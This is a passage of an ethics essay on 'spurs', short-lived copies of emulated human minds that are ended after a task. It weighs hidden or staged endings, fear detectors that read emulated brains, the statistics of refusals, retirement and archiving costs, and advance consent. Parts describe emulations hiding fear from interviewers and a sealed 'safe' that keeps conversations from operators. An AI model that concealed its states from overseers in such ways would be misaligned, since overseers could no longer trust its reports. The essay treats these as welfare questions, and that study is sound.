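The greatest difference between a spur and a dying patient or condemned prisoner is that the spur's original will resume the same life from the previous hour. For a spur that holds the forgetting view, this ought to remove most of what is bad about the ending. It could even tell its operators that its will to live was as strong as ever, because it wants the life that its original will go on living. Researchers who used the patients' rating scale on spurs would have to ask whether a spur meant its own life or its original's.

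But the same fact could make the last minutes harder for a spur that does not identify with the surviving copy. A prisoner facing execution knows that everyone dies, while the frightened spur knows that someone with its face will walk home, eat the dinner it was looking forward to and never think about the spur again. We can't tell from human data how much that would hurt.

### Not telling the spur when it will end

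If a countdown causes the fear, operators could stop a spur without warning, in the middle of a sentence or while it slept. A spur that did not see the ending coming would feel nothing about it.

In the extreme version, operators would not tell the spur that it was a spur. They might copy an emulation while she slept and let the copy wake up believing it was the original. Its calm would rest on a false belief, like that of the spur that expects another rehearsal. The secret would also be hard to keep, because the original would come across work she did not remember doing. Once she knew about the practice, she would have reason to wonder each morning whether she was a spur. Suppose she is awake for 16 hours a day and operators secretly make ten spurs that each run for an hour. Spurs would live 10 of the 26 total waking hours, so whenever she wondered, there would be a 38 percent chance that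 she was a spur. Originals would therefore come to fear being ended, even though they were not going to be.

Operators could be more honest by telling the spur that it is a copy and will end that day, while hiding the exact time. This does not always remove the countdown. If they pick a minute at random within a two-hour window, a spur watching the clock would see its chance of ending in the next minute rise from 1 in 120 at the start to 1 in 10 with ten minutes of the window left.

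To keep the danger constant, operators could give every minute the same 1 in 60 chance of being the last. Such a spur would last an hour on average, and however long it had already run, it could expect another hour. But about 15 percent of spurs would end within ten minutes, and about 5 percent would still be running after three hours. This might suit work that can stop anywhere, such as checking invoices, but it would ruin a proof or a negotiation. The threat would also be present throughout, so the spur would be a little like an animal that has left its shelter and does not know what is nearby. A spur could find an hour of mild unease worse than two minutes of strong fear, and it would do less work.

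Ending a spur in its sleep comes closest to Parfit's pill, but a spur that knew the plan would treat falling asleep as its ending, and dread might keep it awake. Waiting for sleep also costs money. If it took fifteen minutes, it would add a quarter to the computing bill of a one-hour spur. Putting the spur to sleep artificially would be faster but would raise the same problems as sedation near the end.

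Stopping a spur in the middle of its work seems more likely to help, because an absorbed mind pays less attention to how much time it has left. People overestimate how miserable future events will be partly because they imagine them with nothing else going on. Operators can keep a spur absorbed without hiding anything by telling it its schedule and giving it interesting work up to the last minute. The spur would then have to prepare its notes in advance, and it could not spend its final two minutes finishing a letter to later copies.

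### Whether surprise removes the fear or the objection

Canada's assisted dying system has a close parallel to an unannounced ending. A person must normally be able to consent when the procedure takes place, but someone who expects to lose that ability can sign a waiver beforehand. In 2024, 107 people died of natural causes after losing the capacity to consent without having signed a waiver. The waiver is meant to keep illness from blocking a person's decision, not to stop the person from changing their mind.

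An operator might argue that panic takes away a spur's capacity to consent in its last minutes, so its consent at the start of the hour should stand and it is kinder not to announce the moment. This argument has some force if the spur would, on reflection, be ashamed of its panic. But a spur could also discover something in its last minutes that it had not understood before, such as that it does not see the original as itself at all. Its objection would then be better informed than its earlier consent, and ending the spur without warning would keep anyone from hearing that objection.

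Operators could not tell these cases apart without sometimes letting spurs know that the end was near. If operators always ended spurs by surprise, no spur would refuse at the last moment, and the operators might take the absence of refusals as proof of acceptance. The 68 Canadians who turned back could do so because they knew that the time had come. At the same rate, about 4,100 of every million spurs would want to turn back. The real number might be higher or lower, but operators who always used surprise would not find out.

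A spur that is not told the exact minute it will end still keeps most of its freedom if it knows it will end within the hour and can refuse at any time. Operators could also ask each spur, after the copying, whether it wants to know the time. A spur that preferred not to know would not fully meet the first condition for success, which includes knowing when it will end, but that would be its own decision. Neither the original's preference nor her calm would settle the matter for the spur.

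A real way out might make spurs calmer. The volunteers in the virtual maze were least distressed while they could still get away, and some Canadians seem to find comfort in approval for an assisted death, even if they never use it. A spur that knew it could refuse to be ended, or ask to be retired instead, might feel less trapped and so have less need to do either. But the comparison with patients is imperfect, because a patient who delays will still die of the illness, while a spur that refuses could go on living. Having the option could therefore tempt a wavering spur to refuse, as well as comfort it.

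### When calm is likely to fail

A spur would be most likely to lose its calm if it had learned the forgetting view as an argument but never felt it, because fear would be most likely to disrupt its reasoning when it needed that reasoning most. A visible countdown, ten idle minutes at the end, an empty room, and an exit that the spur could see but was not allowed to use would all make calm harder to keep. Spurs would also find it harder if their template had never considered the copy's side of the arrangement, because they would have to adjust to being copies and face their ending within the same hour.

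A spur's acceptance is much more likely to last if the spur looks forward to the original's evening without having to remind itself why. It would then have little to fear as the time approached. The predator experiments would hardly apply, since they depend on something that the volunteer wants to escape. Company, absorbing work, a real chance to refuse and an ending that doesn't alarm the body would also help. If the spur did feel a moment of fear, it might be like Parfit's fear of the drop behind the skyscraper window, which did not change what he believed or meant to do.

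A spur could move from one group to the other as its task gets longer, since a spur that shares Parfit's view has more to lose the longer it has lived apart from its original. Training that kept a one-hour spur calm might fail after three subjective years on a project, and operators who had tested only short tasks would have no warning.

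## Testing for acceptance and planning for refusals

Operators who have chosen, treated or trained a template still have to find out whether its spurs accept being ended, and decide what to do with any that refuse. Shulman suggests checking the loyalties of copies through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. Operators could use the same methods to test for acceptance. They could also halt a spur just before deletion and ask whether it still agrees.

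### Questions and choices

Interviews with emulated minds are more informative than interviews with humans because emulations can be copied. A person remembers the first version of a question when they hear the second, but operators can start two hundred copies from the same moment and ask each half a different version. Suppose 98 of the first hundred say they don't mind stopping at three o'clock, while 70 of the second hundred say they would like another hour. The gap would suggest that the first question was too easy to answer politely, though wanting another hour is not the same as dreading the end. The test would also leave the operators with two hundred extra copies to end or keep running.

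An interviewer may have little to rely on except an emulation's answers, which can hide fear. People's expressions often reveal what they feel, but Hanson pointed out in 1994 that emulations may control their faces more consciously. In *The Age of Em* he describes a "safe", a sealed environment that might encourage candour. Two copies enter, and only a single yes or no comes out. A spur could tell another copy of itself everything it felt, and the operators would learn only whether the pair judged it to be afraid. But the spur might still care about the consequences of its answer, and the operators would have to end both copies to keep the conversation private.

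Choices that require giving something up are harder to fake than answers. Operators could offer a spur either ten more minutes for itself or an extra hour of leisure for its original that evening. If the spur regards the evening as its own, the hour is the better offer. Shulman's soldier might also choose the hour out of loyalty, so the operators could offer other spurs either the ten minutes or an hour of extra work for the cause. The work should appeal more to the soldier than to a spur looking forward to its evening. The operators would have to deliver whatever each spur chose, or the test would be a deception. Even then, the choice would show what the spur valued but not whether it was afraid.

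### Staged endings

Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality while they are inside. Operators could use such a simulation to stage a spur's ending. The spur would finish its work, write its notes and reach its scheduled end, then find that it was still running.

A spur that expected to be ended but was kept running could describe how it felt during the minute it believed was its last. If operators never used such a spur as a template, later spurs would not learn to expect survival.

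The spur's report is useful only to the extent that the spur believed the ending was real. If operators stage one ending in a thousand and tell every original so, a spur has very little reason to expect to survive, and a large workforce still provides plenty of tests. An ordinary countdown should not arouse suspicion, but a more unusual test, such as an unguarded way out, might. Hanson thinks that emulations that suspect they are in a simulation will be especially loyal and reliable. A spur that would escape through a real exit might therefore ignore a staged one because it thought the operators were watching.

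Staging an ending deceives the spur, even if its original agreed to the policy. It also leaves the spur running. If the operators then end it, it faces the prospect twice, and the second time it has good reason to doubt what they tell it. They could let it retire instead, but relief at surviving might affect its account of the minute before.

### Reading the emulated brain

Operators hold the whole state of a spur's brain, so they could monitor every spur's last minutes without lying to it, interrupting it or making extra copies. But they would have difficulty interpreting the activity. A fear detector needs examples labelled as frightened or calm. If the labels come from what copies said, the detector will reproduce their pretences and mistakes. Operators could instead use copies they had frightened with snakes or simulated suffocation, but that would mean deliberately causing fear, and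 the detector may recognize cue-driven fear and miss dread of death.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if fear were rare. Suppose one spur in a thousand is frightened, and the detector flags 99 percent of frightened spurs and 1 percent of calm ones. Among a million spurs, it would flag 990 frightened ones and 9,990 calm ones, so only 9 percent of the flagged spurs would be afraid. It would also miss ten frightened spurs. Operators could question the flagged spurs, but then they would be relying on interviews again.

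The original might be better able to tell whether her spur was afraid. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. An original whose brain was nearly identical to her spur's could replay part of its last minute in her own and notice whether it was frightening. But she would share the spur's surface thoughts while still knowing that she would go on living. She might clearly feel its racing heart but miss its belief that its life was about to end.

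In his Overcoming Bias reply to Shulman, Hanson also wrote that finding and eliminating differences in values between minds might be quite expensive in general. He was writing about loyalty in large organizations. Acceptance of being ended may be even harder to detect, because it involves a feeling and a belief as well as a value.

### Halting at the last step

Operators can stop a spur at the final step before deletion, restart it and ask, "Do you still agree to this?" The spur does not experience the pause, however long it lasts. This is the test closest to the moment of deletion. It need not involve deception if the spur knows beforehand that the operators sometimes ask.

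Canadian law has a similar step. According to *what makes a disease incurable* (2025), people seeking an assisted death at first needed the approval of two clinicians, followed by a ten-day "reflection period". They also had to give final consent just before the procedure. A spur could give final consent in a minute, which would add 0.2 percent to the running time of an eight-hour spur. A reflection period is less practical, since ten subjective days would take as much running time as thirty eight-hour spurs. The original would have to do the reflecting, before she knew what it was like to be the spur.

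Even if the operators ask a spur at the last step whether it accepts being ended, and it says yes, they still have to run it on to its ending, and it might change its mind in the next ten seconds. Asking again can shorten the gap between its last answer and its ending, but cannot eliminate that gap. A spur that expects a question may also stay calm because it believes the real ending is still a little way off.

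The test is worth little unless the operators will accept a refusal. If a spur says no and they delete it anyway, they have learned about fear by ending a mind that had just asked them not to. If they honor every refusal, they need somewhere to put the spurs that refuse, and the resources this takes depend on how many there are.

### Three billion endings a day

Suppose a million spurs work at 1,000 times human speed and each lives for eight subjective hours. Each spur then exists for 28.8 seconds of real time, so the operators replace the whole workforce 3,000 times a day. That is three billion endings a day. If one spur in a million refused, there would be about 3,000 refusals a day. If spurs refused at the rate at which Canadians changed their minds just before an assisted death, there would be about 12 million.

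Operators would probably want to establish a low refusal rate before hiring on this scale. If each spur independently has a probability *p* of refusing, the chance that *n* spurs all stop willingly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if operators see no refusals in *n* trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

Three million endings without a refusal would therefore put the refusal rate below one in a million. This workforce would produce that many in about a minute and a half, or in a day if the operators counted only staged endings and staged one in every thousand. But a rate just below one in a million would still allow almost 3,000 refusals a day. To show that there would be no more than one a day, the operators would need nine billion endings in a row without a refusal, or three days' worth.

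The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but copies of one mind are not independent of each other. If operators start a thousand copies from the same saved state and give them identical experiences, with no randomness in the program, all thousand will do the same thing, and the operators will have run only one trial. Spurs with different tasks will differ, but they still share a character, a mood and often a set of instructions.

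Statisticians make a rough correction for samples that come in groups by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the three million trials use 3,000 copies of each of 1,000 templates, and *r* is only 0.01. The divisor is about 31, so the trials are equivalent to about 97,000 independent ones. The upper limit on the refusal rate rises from one in a million to about one in 32,000, which allows 93,000 refusals a day. If all three million spurs came from one template, they would be equivalent to only about 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3 percent. The correction is crude for events this rare, but it shows that even a huge number of similar copies might provide little reassurance.

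An operator who plans to use only one template can reasonably test only that template's spurs, as long as nothing changes. The spurs could still behave differently if they heard that their original had ended, or if a new kind of task left them idle for their last ten minutes.

Shared causes also affect when refusals happen. An average refusal rate of one in a million could mean 3,000 scattered refusals every day, or none for 333 days and then a million in half a minute. A test lasting several months could easily miss the second pattern. A human supervisor would also react too slowly, because within an hour the operators would have run 125 workforces, and 125 million spurs might have refused.

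### Retiring spurs to slow running

Operators could avoid both endings and refusals by letting every spur retire to a slower speed. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retiree at a thousandth of human speed costs about a millionth as much as a worker at a thousand times human speed. However, the number of retirees would keep growing.

Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that an emulation economy might double roughly every month. If the workforce has been doubling at that rate for many months, the number of spurs that have ever retired equals about 43 days of replacements at the present rate (30 days divided by the natural logarithm of 2). At 3,000 replacements a day per worker, that is about 130,000 retirees for each worker. If each retiree costs a millionth as much to run as a worker, retirees add 13 percent to the workers' running cost. If they run at a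 millionth of human speed, they add 0.013 percent.

| Retirement speed | Subjective time per calendar year | Added cost, eight-hour spurs | Added cost, one-hour spurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | One year | 130 times the workers' cost | 1,040 times the workers' cost |
| A thousandth of human speed | 8.8 hours | 13% | 104% |
| A millionth of human speed | 32 seconds | 0.013% | 0.1% |

One-hour spurs cost more to retire because there are eight times as many of them. Retiring them all at a thousandth of human speed would double the cost of the workforce and use up most or all of the saving that Hanson expects from spurs. The cost of retirement depends on how much subjective time the retirees receive, not on how fast the workers run, because a given amount of subjective time costs about the same at any speed.

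These figures assume that every spur retires, that no retiree ever stops, and that cost stays proportional to speed even for very slow minds. They also assume steady growth. If the workforce stayed the same size, there would be about 1.1 million retirees per worker after a year, and running them at a thousandth of human speed would cost more than running the workers.

The assumption about slow minds may be the weakest, because operators have to store a mind's whole state however slowly it runs. If storing one spur cost a millionth as much as running a worker, storing 130,000 of them would add 13 percent at any speed. Retirement at a millionth of human speed would then save little compared with retirement at a thousandth. The 0.013 percent figure holds only if storing a spur costs less than about a billionth of the cost of running a worker.

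Retirement would also be risky. Hanson warns that instability in the emulation civilization would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property came as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, humans would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. Slow retirees would be even more exposed, because a worker at a thousand times human speed would live almost two years while a retiree at a thousandth of human speed experienced one minute.

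Retiring only the spurs that refuse would be far cheaper. If one in a million refused, operators could run every refuser at ordinary human speed for 0.013 percent of the workers' cost. At the Canadian rate, this would cost about half as much as the workforce, but running refusers at a thousandth of human speed would cost about 0.05 percent as much as the workforce. If an entire workforce suddenly refused, retiring it to human speed would add only 0.1 percent to the cost, as long as the operators stopped making new spurs until they understood the cause.

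The terms of the retirement offer would influence the refusal rate. A spur that thought of its ending as forgetting might still accept a free life at human speed, just as a contented employee might accept a pension. Operators who wanted to use refusals as a sign of fear would have to make retirement good enough that a frightened spur would accept it, but not so good that a calm one would too.

### Archiving a spur without restarting it

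Operators could also save a spur's final state and store it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation, says that death is bad because it irreversibly stops experience and identity, and because it may involve suffering. Emulations could have "partial deaths" that seem less bad, such as when someone returns from a backup without the most recent memories. An archive would make stopping a spur reversible, at least in principle, but if nobody ever restarts the spur, the result is the same as ending it.

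Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems. They would prefer that developers store each system's full state when they terminate it. If that is too expensive, they suggest storing enough information to reconstruct the state exactly, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent of the running budget on this. For an eight-hour spur, that equals the cost of running it for about 29 more seconds.

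Hanson's 1994 essay assumes that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. Storing three billion final states a day would take 375 billion terabytes. Operators could instead store one copy of the template and record each spur's inputs and any random numbers the program used. If a spur's senses received ten million bits a second, its eight hours of input would take up about 36 gigabytes, roughly 1/3,500 of a full state. Running the template again with the recorded inputs and random numbers would recreate the spur.

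However, Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, rerunning a spur that panicked in its last minutes in order to reconstruct it would put a mind through the panic again. Operators who use this method would do better to keep complete final states for any spurs that seemed distressed.

A restarted spur would also find that its old life had gone on without it. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an artificial person who dies parachuting and is restored from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and her partner tells her what she missed. If a spur woke after five months, an original working at a thousand times human speed would have experienced more than 400 years, and Hanson expects emulations to be too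 inflexible to compete after a few centuries. The spur and its original would have far less in common than on the day the spur was saved, and the spur's skills would be out of date.

Even so, an archive might comfort some spurs, because they would not experience the wait and hardware might be cheaper when they woke. That comfort would depend on a promise they could not check. Schwitzgebel argues that secretly deleting Shriya's backup would wrong her even if she never needed it, though he is unsure how to describe the wrong. Operators who promised to keep an archive and later deleted it to save money would do something similar to billions of spurs, none of whom would find out.

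### Consent before the copying

Hanson would settle the matter before the spur exists, through the advance agreement he proposed in his reply to Shulman. His 1994 essay describes a contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. She might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living and better than never having existed. Eight hours of pleasant work would probably meet that test.

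This is a good reason to create the spur but a weaker reason to end it. Once the spur exists, it is choosing only between stopping and going on. If parents had a child only on condition that they could end its life at ten, ten happy years would not make killing the child permissible. Hanson could answer that the child never agreed to anything, whereas the spur remembers agreeing that morning.

A spur's memory of its agreement matters. Schwitzgebel asks whether Shriya must give the lectures that she promised after her last backup and can't remember promising. He thinks perhaps she should if the backup is five months old, and maybe not if it is five years old. A spur can't use forgetting as an excuse, since it remembers the agreement and the reasons for it.

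Parfit's theory also seems to favour the agreement. Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, discusses people who refuse life-saving treatment in advance and then lose psychological continuity with their earlier selves. She notes that, on Parfit's view, such a decision might not be an act of self-determination, because it would in effect decide for someone else. A spur, by contrast, is as closely connected psychologically to the mind that agreed as anyone is to who they were that morning.

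However, the earlier agreement is not enough by itself, whether or not the spur is the same person who gave it. If it is the same person, it would ordinarily be able to withdraw its consent, as Canadians could until the procedure began. If it is a different person, the original had no authority to agree to the spur's death.

If the spur is a different person, the original is also a poor choice to decide for it, because an original who will spend the spur's earnings has a conflict of interest. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that a committee could consent on behalf of a digital mind that does not exist yet. The committee would resemble those that review medical research, and its members would put the new mind's interests first.

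### Binding a later self

There are better arguments for letting the earlier agreement bind. People sometimes want protection from their own later decisions, as when a gambler asks a casino to turn her away. Bostrom and Shulman list protection from momentary temptation and the ability to make stable promises among the possible benefits of modifying minds. An original might sincerely want the operators to ignore what her spur says in its last five minutes, because she expects it to panic.

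She might also point out that when she agreed, she had the same stake in every copy, and she judged the arrangement worthwhile both for the copy that would work and for the one that would go home. It seems unfair for a spur to accept the benefits of such an agreement and then object to its own part in it. If every spur could do this, nobody could confidently sell an hour of a spur's work.

If the casino wrongly turns the gambler away, she loses an evening and can complain the next day, but nobody can apologize to a deleted spur. The gambler also benefits from her own restraint, whereas the spur's restraint benefits its original. The spur shares in that benefit only if the forgetting view is true or it cares about its original. A spur that refuses may be denying that it shares in the benefit.

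It may be fair for someone to pay when an agreement is broken, but that does not justify ending the spur. When a worker breaks a contract, courts usually award damages rather than force the worker to do the job. Operators could charge the original, who made the agreement and is still earning. She would then have a financial reason not to make spurs unless she was confident they would accept being ended. The charge might also make spurs that cared about her hesitate to refuse, so it would have to be small enough not to become a threat.

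The argument that refusals would destroy the market depends on how common they are. If they are as rare as one in a million, honouring them costs almost nothing, so there is little to gain from overriding them. If they are common and the alternative to deletion is modest, many originals must have been wrong about how their spurs would feel, so their consent is weak evidence of what the spurs would accept. Either way, the original's agreement doesn't give operators a good reason to delete a spur that is asking to continue.

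Once calm, a spur might be grateful that the operators had ignored its panic. But if they can pause it without affecting its experience, they don't have to choose between obeying it and deleting it while it is panicking. They can restart it in quiet surroundings, with company and no countdown, and ask again. If it then wants to stop, they have the consent of the spur itself. If it still refuses, panic is a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

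### Consent that somebody engineered

An absence of refusals would reveal little if operators had trained spurs never to refuse. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even minds as capable as an adult human's. They are especially concerned about cases where somebody engineers the consent. They also worry that, because employers want compliance, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies form "an enormous exploited underclass." This second case closely resembles the selection process Hanson expects.

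They also say we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. By that standard, operators should look for suffering in spurs that agree as well as in those that refuse.

One of their proposed safeguards, which could help with training, is to have earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. Operators could save a copy of a template before training it, then restart the copy afterwards and show it complete recordings of the trained spurs' last hours. If the untrained copy thought the training had only taught the spurs to keep quiet, it could block the new template.

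This lets the earlier self stop operators from changing a mind. Unlike Hanson's contracts, it does not let the earlier self order them to end a mind that objects. One weakness is that the operators would choose which saved state to consult and could keep looking until they found one that approved. The restarted reviewer would also need some kind of future after giving its verdict.

### Handling a refusal

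A spur that refuses would need a fair hearing, and a small number of emulated reviewers could provide these hearings. Suppose each refusal takes a reviewer one subjective hour. A reviewer that ran at a thousand times human speed and worked half the time could hear 12,000 cases a day. If one spur in a million refused, there would be 3,000 refusals a day, which one reviewer could handle. At the Canadian rate, there would be 12 million, and operators would need about a thousand reviewers, or 0.1 percent of the number of workers.

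The reviewers should not be copies of the spur's original or depend on its operators for their hardware. They would also need the power to order alternatives to deletion, such as giving a spur twenty more minutes to write down a proof or letting it retire. If many spurs from one template refused for the same reason, the reviewers should be able to stop further copying.

Refusing spurs might also want to go on working. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, so a refuser could perhaps earn enough to rent its own. But it would compete with new spurs from the same template, which would cost half or a third as much because they wouldn't need to sleep, so its surest way to make a living might be to make spurs of its own.

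These questions would arise before anyone had built a spur economy. Carboncopies, an organization concerned with whole-brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the field's ethical problems. The makers of the first human emulation would probably produce many flawed versions, and some might be distressed or unable to answer a question clearly. None would have agreed, as a spur might, to end after a day's work. If the makers kept each version's final state, someone who later understood its fault might be able to repair it and ask whether it accepted being ended.
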